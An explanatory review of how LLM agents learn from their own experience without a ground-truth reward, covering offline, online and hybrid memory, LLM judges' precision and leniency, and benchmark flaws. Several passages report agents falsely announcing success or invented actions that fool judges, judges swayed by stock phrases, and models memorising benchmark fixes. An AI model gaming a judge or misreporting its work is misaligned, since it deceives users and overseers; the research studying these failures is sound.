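# How LLM agents improve from their own experience without a ground-truth reward: offline, online and hybrid learning

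## Language agents, missing rewards and the three learning settings

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as clicking a button or editing a file, and returns the results to the model. Agents now do clerical work in browsers, repair programs and operate desktop software. By default, an agent starts every task from the same point, so anything it learned about a company's booking system during one task is lost before the next unless it was stored.

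The standard remedy is reinforcement learning. An agent tries things, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and shifts towards whatever scored well. This works when there is a reliable measure of success, called a ground-truth reward, but much of the work people give to agents doesn't come with one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for an agent to improve from the record of its own attempts, using a weaker signal in place of the reward, such as another model's assessment or an error message.

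### One task, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a meeting room for twelve people on 4 March. The agent opens the booking site and receives the text of the page, which has a date field, a field for the number of guests and a Submit button. This text is an observation. The agent types "04/03" into the date field, which is an action, and receives a new observation, the same page with the date filled in. It enters the number of guests, presses Submit and reaches a page with the words "Thank you for your booking". It then reports success and stops.

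The manager may now have a room on 4 March or on 3 April, depending on whether the site puts the day or the month first, and the last page doesn't show which. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use much the same case in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* to explain that websites are hard to learn from because a form can appear to go through without showing the agent whether each entry was right. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of computer-use agents, has a similar example from software testing, where an edited title looks saved until the browser reloads the page and the old title comes back.

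A trajectory is the whole record, from the request through every observation and action to the end. At step t, the agent has a history h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t) of observations o and actions a. Its policy π gives each possible next action a probability based on that history, π(a_t | h_t). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard reinforcement-learning version, where the history also contains a reward r after each action, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The booking agent's situation is the same except that it has no rewards.

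In the same notation, the difficulty is that the reward depends on the true state of the environment, while the agent receives only observations. In the booking example, the state is the contents of the database and the observations are web pages, and the page does not show that the database holds the wrong date.

### Why the reward is missing, and how a benchmark gets round it

A booking site has little reason to open its database to a visitor's agent. Even with access, someone would have to work out what the correct entry is for each request. NorthCUA's developers do this for every training task by preparing the files or records, a starting state and a condition that the finished result must meet. If the task is to flag all overdue items on a list, they note in advance which items qualify. With roughly 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks prepared this way, they could run ordinary reinforcement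 learning, and their largest model's score on one web benchmark rose from 69.6% to 73.9%. An office manager making a new request supplies no prepared records, starting state or success condition. A mistake may also be discovered late, and if twelve people turn up in March to an occupied room, hardly anyone will trace the problem back to one date field.

Benchmarks get round the problem by keeping scoring separate from learning. Researchers host a copy of the website and write the tasks themselves, so they know how each should end. When the agent stops, a small program called a checker inspects the database, the final web address or the agent's answer and records a pass or a failure. Researchers use this result only to report performance. The agent and any procedure that updates it don't receive the result, and work only from the kind of material a deployed agent would have. Researchers then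 measure improvement as the difference between the agent's success rates with and without learning.

This arrangement fails if the checker's verdict leaks back to the learner, which can be hard to spot. Suppose researchers collect a thousand trajectories, discard those the checker rejected and train on the rest. The training data contains no scores, but the learner still receives the reward signal through the choice of trajectories.

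### Offline, online and hybrid

*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) sorts learning agents by when they obtain their trajectories. In offline learning, the trajectories exist beforehand. The booking agent might learn from two hundred old bookings, then go into service and learn nothing further. In online learning, the agent may start with no experience. It attempts a task, learns from that trajectory, uses the lesson in the next task, and so on. Hybrid learning starts offline and continues online. Some systems instead alternate between the two.

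Developers of an offline learner can test the exact agent they will release, but if a website later changes its date format, that agent will keep entering dates the old way. An online learner can adapt to the change, but its performance on task 40 depends on the previous 39 tasks and their order, and a false lesson from task 3 may still affect it.

In reinforcement learning, "offline", "online" and "hybrid" have other meanings. Offline data is a fixed set of recorded steps, each normally accompanied by its reward, so the learner can work out which actions paid off. Two hundred old bookings without scores would not qualify. "Online" means that the policy being trained gathers new trajectories as it learns. Li and colleagues follow this usage when they class reinforcement learning as "online evolution" and training on ready-made trajectories as "offline evolution". Online training in this sense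 can take place entirely in a laboratory, so an agent that trains this way for a month and then reaches its users with no further learning is not an online learner as Liu and colleagues use the term. "Hybrid" can refer to training that mixes on-policy updates, which use trajectories from the current version of the policy, with off-policy updates, which use trajectories from an older version, another model or a person. This training need not involve any deployed tasks.

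### Written memory or weights

When an agent learns doesn't determine what the learning changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t). θ is the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Σ is the scaffold around the model: instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Behaviour depends on both, so a lasting update to either can count as learning. The pages that the agent read while booking the room don't normally last, because they are in its context (the text given to the model), which is cleared when the task ends.

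Written memory is text in the scaffold. After the booking, a procedure might distil the trajectory into a note, "this site puts the month first", and add it to the context the next time a booking comes up. A weight update instead trains the model further, until it tends to type the month first without the note. Both procedures share the problem of finding the right lesson when the last page showed no sign of a mistake.

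Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and expensive but stable, with effects across everything the model does, and scaffold updates as faster, easier to reverse and more tied to their context. A person can read a bad note and delete it, but undoing a bad weight update usually means restoring an earlier copy of the model and losing whatever else it learned in between. In theoretical terms, a weight update fits the usual picture of reinforcement learning, where the decision problem stays fixed and the policy improves, whereas a new memory or tool changes the problem itself by changing what the agent observes or can do.

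| Setting | Written memory changes | Weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Notes come from collected trajectories; the store then stays fixed | Further training on collected trajectories; the model then stays fixed |
| Online | The agent adds or revises notes after its tasks and uses them on later ones | Training continues on trajectories from deployment |
| Hybrid | The store starts with notes from collected trajectories and keeps growing | The model trains before deployment and goes on training during it |

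Contextual Experience Replay appears in every cell of the written-memory column because it was tested in all three settings. Early experience, the method of Zhang and colleagues, belongs in the offline cell for weights. A developer may also combine the columns by training the model before release and letting it add to a written memory afterwards.

### Reward-free learning can still have supervision

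An agent with no reward may have plenty of other help. The plainest kind is a human demonstration. In imitation learning the developer has pairs of a situation s_i and the action a_i that an expert took in it, and trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i),

which amounts to raising the probability of the expert's action in each recorded situation. No reward appears in the formula. Yet an expert has supplied an answer at every step, which is more detailed guidance than a single pass or failure at the end. Its weakness, as Zhang and colleagues explain, is that the agent never observes what follows a wrong action. Once it strays onto a page that no expert visited, it has nothing to imitate, and errors compound. Their own method adds such consequences to the training data, still without a reward.

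An error message is a weaker form of supervision. If the booking site rejects "31/02", the agent can infer that this entry was wrong, but not that the entries the site accepted were right. The site would accept "04/03" even if the agent had swapped the day and month. Test results have a similar limit. A software project usually comes with tests that an agent can run after changing the code, and a new failure is a useful warning. But tests that passed before the repair would also pass if the agent changed nothing, so passing them again does not show that the bug is fixed.

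Experiments described as "reward-free" can involve very different amounts of human labour. For the offline runs on one web benchmark, Liu and colleagues had people explore the sites for three hours and devise tasks, and human annotators then recorded correct trajectories for those tasks. An online run that starts with an empty memory has none of this data, so equal scores would be a better result for the online agent.

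### The test environments and their condition

Four benchmarks recur in this research. WebArena has 812 tasks on five self-hosted websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and a site for software projects. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, modelled on apps such as Gmail and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing code. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent must resolve each one by changing the code.

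SWE-bench Verified is saturated and discredited. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, had already abandoned it in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve. Some of the hidden tests required a function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for fixes that were not part of the task. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

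OpenAI judged about 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, to be flawed and extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. A score of 97% leaves only 15 failures, so the top model must have passed at least 67 of these flawed problems. It may have passed a few by lucky guesses, but it seems more likely that it remembered the published fixes for most of them. An agent that has already memorized the answers has little to learn from experience.

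The tests also pass some code that they should reject. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review code changes that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

The best agents have nearly saturated AppWorld and ALFWorld. According to *Position* (2026), AppWorld has 457 programming interfaces, about 100 fictitious users and 750 tasks, with a harder "challenge" set that uses apps unseen before the test. Its checker runs unit tests on changes to the apps' databases, according to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026). The best published result on the normal test set in Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal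 (test)* was 91.2% by March 2026. Entries from April 2026 go as low as 3%, so the benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker agents. ALFWorld uses the simulator's state to determine success, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the best scores at around 90%.

WebArena is less saturated, though its original checkers are unreliable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 23 attempts that WebArena had recorded as failures and found that five had succeeded. The sample is small and, because it contains only recorded failures, can't show how often the checkers pass unsuccessful attempts. *WebArena Verified*, a repaired version based on an audit of all 812 tasks, reduced these false failures by about 11% for the agent its developers tested. On this version, *NorthCUA Technical Report* reports scores of 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra,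 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73.9% for its own largest model, though that model completed only 17 of the 48 tasks that span several sites. People scored 78.24% on the original WebArena.

Two features of the original WebArena make it hard to tell whether an agent has learned. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so a later task is often an earlier one with the names changed, and an agent that remembers the earlier one can look as though it has improved in general. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that the sites also keep their contents from one task to the next. If an agent wrongly cancels an order in task 10 that it needs in task 30, the later failure would look like a failure to learn. Their replacement has 300 separately written tasks on 20 web applications and resets the applications before every attempt. The best agents so far solve 62.3% of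 the tasks.

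## Signals that can stand in for the reward, and how accurate they are

A deployed agent has no checker, so it needs another source of information for telling which of its bookings went wrong. Ren and colleagues sort the possible sources into three groups: solutions the model writes, its evaluations of its own work, and experience from an environment. Only the environment can supply facts about the booking site that were never in the model. Self-evaluation can still help, because a model often rates a good answer correctly even when it would rarely have produced that answer.

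### Six substitute signals

The most plentiful signal is the next state, which is what the agent observes after an action. Predicting this observation from the history and the action requires no labelling, and it can teach an agent that a calendar icon opens a month view, or that a site ignores dates typed with full stops. The agent can't learn this way whether anyone wanted the effect, and it misses effects that don't appear on the screen.

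*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to turn the observation that follows an action into a training signal. The second model rates the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority rating becomes the action's score. If the observation also contains a correction, the second model condenses it into a hint. The agent's own model then goes over the situation again with the hint in its context, and the change in its probabilities shows, word by word, how the action should have differed. A passing test gives a score but no hint, while an error trace that points to a particular line can give both. The observation comes from the environment, but the score is a language model's interpretation of it and may be wrong.

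Execution feedback is the kind of next state that comes from running a command or a piece of code, such as an exit code, an error message or a list of passed and failed tests. It reveals only violations of conditions that somebody wrote down. Where no tests exist, a model can write them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) had models write tests for code that other models had built, and reports that only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong. Most of the wrong tests demanded behaviour that the specification left open. The software that ran the tests caused more errors than the wrong tests did. It reported every test of one common type as failed, and the fault was discovered only when a builder model rejected the reported failures.

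Checkers for whole agent tasks are harder to write. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by language models and finds that most wrongful rejections come from checkers that reject every attempt at their task. Across the conditions of one experiment, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did this, and they accounted for 93% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. If an agent discarded every checker that never passes an attempt, it would also lose correct checkers for tasks it can't yet do.

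An LLM judge takes the request and some or all of the trajectory as input and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It is the most widely applicable signal because it needs no tests or database access. It can't detect a mistake that doesn't show up in its input, and it may wrongly treat the agent's own account of events as accurate.

Agreement among repeated attempts can stand in for the reward without a separate judge. The system runs the same task several times and takes the most common answer, along with the share of attempts that gave it. Some training methods treat this majority answer as correct. Agreement can't expose a mistake that all the attempts share. If the model assumes that dates put the day first when the site puts the month first, ten attempts will agree on the wrong date. Voting also makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right.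 With two possible answers and independent attempts, a three-vote majority is right 64.8% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35.2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting works better when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then be the most common even if only 40% of attempts give it. Agents also can't always repeat a task safely, since ten attempts at booking a room may leave ten bookings unless the site can be reset.

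Relabelling replaces a trajectory's original instruction with one that describes what the agent achieved, whether or not that was what the user asked for. If an agent books 3 April by mistake, the trajectory is still a good demonstration of how to book 3 April. However, the new instruction can be wrong. A model that reads only a thank-you page that doesn't show the date can't tell that the agent booked 3 April, and if it writes "4 March" the result is a false demonstration. Even a correct new label doesn't show how to reach the original goal, and relabelled trajectories tend to show things the agent already does easily. The related hindsight methods that Wang and colleagues review, which add a correction to the context afterwards, all work on fixed datasets.

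User reactions are the only signal in this list that comes from the person who knows what the request meant. The signal is the approval or disapproval in the user's next message, sometimes with a correction. For example, "You should have checked the file first" shows the agent that it made a mistake and what it should have done instead. A user who asks for the same thing again is usually dissatisfied, but may have changed their mind. A reaction can't reveal a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. If the agent wrongly reports that the room is booked, the office manager will probably just say thanks. The personal-agent experiments in *OpenClaw-RL* used simulated users, so they can't show how often real people leave errors uncorrected.

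### What a model's own judgement can add

Two theoretical accounts explain how a model could improve by evaluating its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the possible gain. Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers by the true standard, which the learner doesn't see. A verifier g examines the answers and a filter keeps some of them, which gives a new distribution

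f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y),

where w is 1 for an answer that g approves and 0 for one that it rejects. (Graded weights are also possible.) The generation-verification gap is the gain from filtering:

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Further training then teaches the model to match the filtered distribution. If the trained model's quality is at most ε below that distribution's, the model has improved by at least gap − ε. The gain disappears if the model always gives the same answer, the verifier can't tell good answers from bad, or training doesn't make the model match the filtered distribution.

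Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and measured how much accuracy rose when each model filtered its own answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing with almost every verification method, even though they got some answers right. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every size, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. This was true even of a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, filtering helped only the largest models, but by a lot. One solved 8.8% of puzzles before filtering, and filtering added 17 percentage points. A website's date convention is closer to trivia than to sudoku, so self-evaluation alone is little help there.

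Repeating the cycle on grade-school mathematics soon stopped helping. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this took no longer with larger models. The chance that at least one of many attempts was correct also went down, possibly because the verifier failed to recognise rare correct answers and training removed them. Some of the early improvement came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

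Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, begin with an objection from information theory. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of processing a model's output can create information that the model lacked. Their reply is that a model may hold knowledge that it seldom expresses. Finding the most probable complete answer can require a search through an enormous number of sequences, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. They therefore define a self-reward, r_self(y | x), which measures how certain the model is of an answer, and use the name sharpening for any process that shifts the model towards answers with a high self-reward. In the simplest version

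r_self(y | x) = log π(y | x),

so the model learns to give directly the answers that it already considers most probable.

One way to do this is to sample N answers to each question and train the model on the one with the highest self-reward. This works if the original model has enough coverage, meaning that good answers are probable enough to appear in the sample. Another way is reinforcement learning with r_self as the reward and a penalty for moving far from the original model. With deliberate exploration, this can find answers that ordinary sampling would miss. Huang and colleagues prove that both methods can maximise the self-reward, but whether confident answers are also correct has to be tested empirically. In their experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the standard procedure of picking the most likely next token at each step.

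Interacting with an environment removes the limit that the data-processing inequality sets. Let E be the booking site's date convention, M the model and Y anything the model writes without visiting the site. Y can depend on E only through M, so I(E; Y) ≤ I(E; M), where I is the amount of information that two quantities share. An observation from the site depends on E directly, so it can give the agent new information. The thank-you page doesn't help, because it is the same under both conventions. But if the agent types "25/03", a site that checks its dates will accept the entry if the day comes first and reject it if the month does, so the agent learns the convention without any reward.

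### The selection arithmetic

The commonest use of these signals is to select trajectories: the agent learns from those that a judge approves and ignores the rest. How many of the approved ones are correct depends on the judge and also on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the true success rate, a the probability that the judge approves a success, and ℓ its leniency, the probability that it approves a failure. The share of approvals that are correct, known as precision, is then

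precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·ℓ).

A judge that is right 72.7% of the time on both successes and failures has a = 0.727 and ℓ = 0.273. If 400 of 1,000 trajectories are successes, it approves about 291 of them and 164 of the 600 failures, so 64% of its approvals are correct. If only 100 are successes, it approves about 73 of them and 246 of the 900 failures, so only 23% of its approvals are correct, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Its approvals are therefore less reliable on tasks with a low success rate, which are the ones where an agent most needs to learn.

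Methods such as *ReasoningBank* (2025), which draws lessons from failures as well as successes, also depend on the judge's rejections. If the agent truly succeeds on 40% of its attempts, one in five of the attempts this judge rejects is actually a success. If it succeeds on 10%, the figure is about one in 25. For an agent that usually fails, the judge's rejections are therefore far more reliable than its approvals.

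The formula also connects selection to the generation-verification gap. For a single task attempted many times, filtering raises the success rate from p to the judge's precision, so the gap is

precision − p = p(1 − p)(a − ℓ) / (p·a + (1 − p)·ℓ).

For the judge above, the gap is 24 points at 40% success and 13 points at 10%. If the agent never succeeds (p = 0), even a perfect judge has no successes to select. The gap is positive only if the judge approves successes more often than failures (a > ℓ).

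Overall accuracy doesn't determine a and ℓ. At 40% true success, a judge with 72.7% accuracy might approve every success and 45.5% of the failures, for a precision of 59%. Another judge with the same accuracy might approve only 32% of the successes and none of the failures, for a precision of 100%. At 10% true success, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but useless for selection.

Real judges can also be equally accurate but differ in precision. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found two judges that were both 88.8% accurate on a set of phone tasks, but one had a precision of 93.7% and the other 80.2%. They then trained the same agent with each judge as the reward. The agent's best success rate on the easier tasks was 42.6% with the more precise judge and 39.9% with the other. This is weak evidence that higher precision helps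 training when accuracy is equal, because the two agents were level on the full task set at the end of training. The effect of accuracy seems clearer. The agent reached 45.4% with a judge that was 92.2% accurate, and 54.6% with the benchmark's own rule-based checker, which was 94.6% accurate.

### How accurate LLM judges are

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of judges for web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 trajectories, from four agents on five benchmarks, as successes or failures. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The precision of the 12 LLM judges ranged from 52.5% to 69.8%, and the most precise was a GPT-4o judge that read the text of the final page.

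The judges made mistakes much like those of someone reading the agent's report in a hurry. In one case, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the one in the second row, and the judge accepted the description.

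The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. For example, when an agent is asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, WebArena's checker accepts only the park's name and rejects a full sentence saying that it is Acadia National Park. These missed successes changed the ranking of the agents. On WebArena, the checker put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, by 29.5% to 25.6%, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead, by 42.3% to 33.3%. An agent could therefore appear to improve at its tasks just by learning to give shorter answers.

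The WebArena counts here are calculated from the published percentages. Of 310 trajectories, 119 succeeded and 191 failed. The GPT-4o judge approved 106 of the successes and 45 of the failures, a leniency of about 24%. The official checker approved 64 of the successes and 17 of the failures, a leniency of 9%.

Newer judges are more precise on this benchmark, but many are too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that recent general-purpose models had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. Kev-4B, a small model that specialises in such decisions, recognised 88.0% of successes with a precision of 65.3%. Part of such a difference comes from the threshold for approval. If a judge returns a probability of success, a developer who wants clean training data can set the threshold at, for example, 90% instead of 50% and accept the loss of some good trajectories.

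On harder material, judges tend to err the other way, by approving failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers, each labelled by three annotators. Across all the judges, wrongful approvals outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with a leniency of 11%. On 284 hard cases, mostly ones that had divided the annotators, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which is no better than rejecting everything, since 70% of these trajectories were failures. One small open model approved 98.5% of the hard failures.

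Sun and colleagues traced the judges' leniency to the agent's own commentary. Removing the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. The judges evidently relied more on the agent's text than on the screenshots, so an agent that wrongly announced success often convinced them. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so deleting it doesn't solve the problem. Good judgement is also expensive. Running Claude Opus 4.8 over the full set cost about $100, or ten cents per trajectory. At that rate, judging a training run with millions of trajectories would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

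A better procedure can lower leniency. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called the Universal Verifier, which first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. Its leniency was 1% on 140 trajectories labelled by the developers' colleagues and 8% on 106 labelled by outside annotators, compared with 45% and 60% for an older judge based on GPT-4o. Changing only the older judge's model, from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5.2, mostly made that judge stricter. Its leniency on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it missed rose from 24% to 44%.

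The table below applies the selection arithmetic to these measurements. The last two columns assume that a judge's error rates stay the same at other success rates, which is optimistic if the success rate is low because the tasks are harder.

| Judge and test set | Successes approved | Failures approved | Correct approvals at 40% true success | Correct approvals at 10% true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
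| GPT-4o judge, WebArena | 89% | 24% | 72% | 30% |
| Official checker, WebArena | 54% | 9% | 80% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer tasks | 91% | 11% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard cases only | 70% | 30% | 61% | 20% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels | 68% | 1% | 98% | 88% |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels | 69% | 8% | 85% | 49% |

When few attempts succeed, leniency matters more than anything else in the table. The Universal Verifier approves almost the same share of successes in both of its test sets, but its precision falls from 88% to 49% as leniency rises from 1% to 8%. With so few trajectories, the 1% figure could easily be off by a few points, and an agent's developer would want a much more exact estimate.

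The human labels are uncertain too. When the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also applied their own guidelines to 30 trajectories that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled as successes, and counted 8 of them as failures. Those guidelines treat an unrequested side effect as a failure, such as when an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what success means.

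A judge's leniency also changes once an agent learns from its verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic grading, describes experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to get wrong answers approved. Average leniency reached 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. An agent that trains against such a judge may find these tricks without intending to deceive, because training makes any output that wins approval more likely.

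### Why recall on injected faults can mislead

Researchers can avoid the need for human labels by creating the mistakes themselves. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a script that handles customer-support cases correctly. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, confirms eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case on, and replies. A second program alters one step and replays the case in the simulated support system. This produced 400 trajectories with exact labels, of which 100 are correct and 300 are faulty, split equally among six types of fault.

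The judge's task here is to flag faulty trajectories, so recall means the share of faults that it flags, or 1 − ℓ in the notation above. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four of the six types of fault, because in those types the final reply is identical to the one in the clean trajectory. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without confirming eligibility sends the same message as one that did confirm it. The judge's recall on these four types was still between 34% and 76%, but it also flagged 33 of the 100 clean trajectories. Recall was higher for some types only because they occurred in the kinds of case where the judge flagged more trajectories, whether or not they were faulty.

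Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty trajectory with the clean one it came from, and subtracts the rate of flags on the clean ones from the rate on the faulty ones. In the notation of the selection arithmetic, this is (1 − ℓ) − (1 − a) = a − ℓ, the same difference that determines whether selection helps. The difference was zero for the four types. Over all six types, the judge's recall was 61%, but the paired difference was 16 points. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, which gave it a recall of 99% but a paired difference of about zero.

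The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it received every step and an instruction to check each one. It flagged every fault of the four types and none of the 100 clean trajectories, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A further experiment varied the input and the instruction separately. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the paired difference on the four types was 69 points, compared with 100 when it was told to check each step. The instruction to check each step did not help when the steps were missing, so the model needed to see them. When it could, the instruction helped it catch less obvious faults, such as an agent looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

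Even the step-checking judge rarely compared the final reply with the evidence. In one trajectory, the agent did everything correctly but added in its reply that it had also cancelled the customer's subscription. The record showed no cancellation, yet the judge checked all six steps, found no errors and declared the trajectory clean with 92% confidence. The study used four invented sentences of this kind. The judge caught one of them in all eight trajectories that contained it, but caught the other three in only one of 42. Taking a majority of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable improvement.

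The faults that a real agent makes are different again, and checking each step lost its large advantage on them. When the 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 cases itself, a rule-based check found 13 faulty ones, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge, which was the same model and therefore a self-judge, flagged 6 of the 13 faulty cases and 4 of the other 47, a difference of 38 percentage points between the two rates. The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 and 18, a difference of 46 points. These results are too close to rank the judges on so few cases. In all seven faulty cases that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written to the customer as if the matter were settled.

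## Written memory tested offline, online and hybrid

The fairest way to compare the three settings is to run one system in all of them with the same model and prompts, so that only the source of the trajectories changes. Three systems with a written memory have results of this kind: Contextual Experience Replay (CER), Agent Workflow Memory and Agentic Context Engineering.

### How Contextual Experience Replay works

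CER, a method by Liu and colleagues, needs only trajectories as input. It takes notes on both successes and failures without using a judge to tell them apart, whereas ReasoningBank has a judge sort them first.

After a task, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) reads the trajectory and the task's goal and writes two kinds of note, page summaries and skills. A page summary gives a page's name, address, contents and possible uses. For example, one summary covers the page on WebArena's forum site that lists all the forums. A skill is a procedure for part of a task, such as sorting a list of posts, with each step given as both an explanation and an example action. The model has instructions to replace specific details with placeholders, so a trajectory about the books forum should yield a skill for reaching any forum by name.

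CER then adds the new notes to its store. The model that writes the notes also receives the existing ones and an instruction not to repeat them. CER has no step for removing a note that turns out to be wrong.

Before the next task, the model reads the goal, a description of the website and all the stored notes, then selects up to five page summaries and five skills. A small program turns these into plain text and adds them to the agent's context. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task was to post a question about games consoles in a forum where someone was likely to answer. The agent clicked on "Wiki" when it had no notes, but went straight to the forums page's address when it had the summary of that page in its context.

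The settings differ in when the model distils trajectories. Offline, it distils all the collected trajectories before the first test task. Online, it starts with an empty store and distils each test task's trajectory before the next task begins. A hybrid run distils at both stages.

WebArena's task 31 shows why task order can matter. The agent has to find the user who made the latest post in a forum called photoshopbattles, then count that user's comments with more downvotes than upvotes. The online agent failed because the task comes early in the sequence and it had not yet learned how to sort posts. The hybrid agent started with notes from five human demonstrations on the forum site, two of which required sorting posts to find the most commented and the most controversial one in a forum. It used the page summary to find the list of forums, used the sorting skill to find the latest post,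 and completed the task. An online agent might learn the same skill from task 50, but it wouldn't go back to task 31.

### CER's results on WebArena

The table gives success rates in per cent, with GPT-4o as the model. The offline and hybrid runs used about five to ten human demonstrations per site, on tasks that did not overlap with the test.

| Setting | Shop | Shop admin | Forum | Software projects | Map | All tasks | Extra input tokens |
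|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26.6 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Offline | 29.2 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 33.4 | 7,885 |
| Online | 29.2 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 33.2 | 16,337 |
| Hybrid | 32.8 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 36.7 | 20,631 |

Offline and online learning each raised the success rate by about nine points, and their results differed by only about two of the 812 tasks. The hybrid agent solved about 27 more tasks than the offline one, a lead of 3.3 points. It had the highest success rate on every site, though its lead on the software and map sites was under one point. Each setting has only one score. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores would be roughly 2.4 points. The nine-point gains are much larger than that, but the hybrid agent's overall lead could be partly luck.

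The token counts appear to be averages per task. Online learning uses more tokens than offline learning because the model distils a trajectory after every task, while an offline agent only retrieves notes. Liu and colleagues also give the increases as percentages, but these imply a different baseline count for each setting, so the absolute counts are safer to rely on. Offline learning achieved the same gain with about half the extra tokens, though this comparison leaves out the time people spent on the demonstrations.

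Page summaries and skills both contributed. On the forum tasks, the online agent scored 37.7% with the full store, 35.1% without page summaries and 33.3% without skills. The agent without memory scored 22.8%, so either kind of note alone provided most of the gain. Page summaries are particularly useful in a browser because the agent can jump to any address it knows, unlike most agents in a building or a game.

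The size of the gain depended on the model and the website. On the software site, hybrid learning raised success from 21.4% to 37.2% with GPT-4o, but only from 17.3% to 22.0% with Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker model. Llama had trouble formatting its output, which also made its skills less usable. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark where many tasks involve images, Liu and colleagues tested only online learning, to save money. Success rose from 26.2% to 31.9%, mostly because of a ten-point rise on the shopping site. It rose by less than one point on the classified-advertisements site.

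CER also helped when the agent tried each forum task three times and a language model picked the best trajectory, raising the score from 43.1% without memory to 52.6%.

### What true labels would have added

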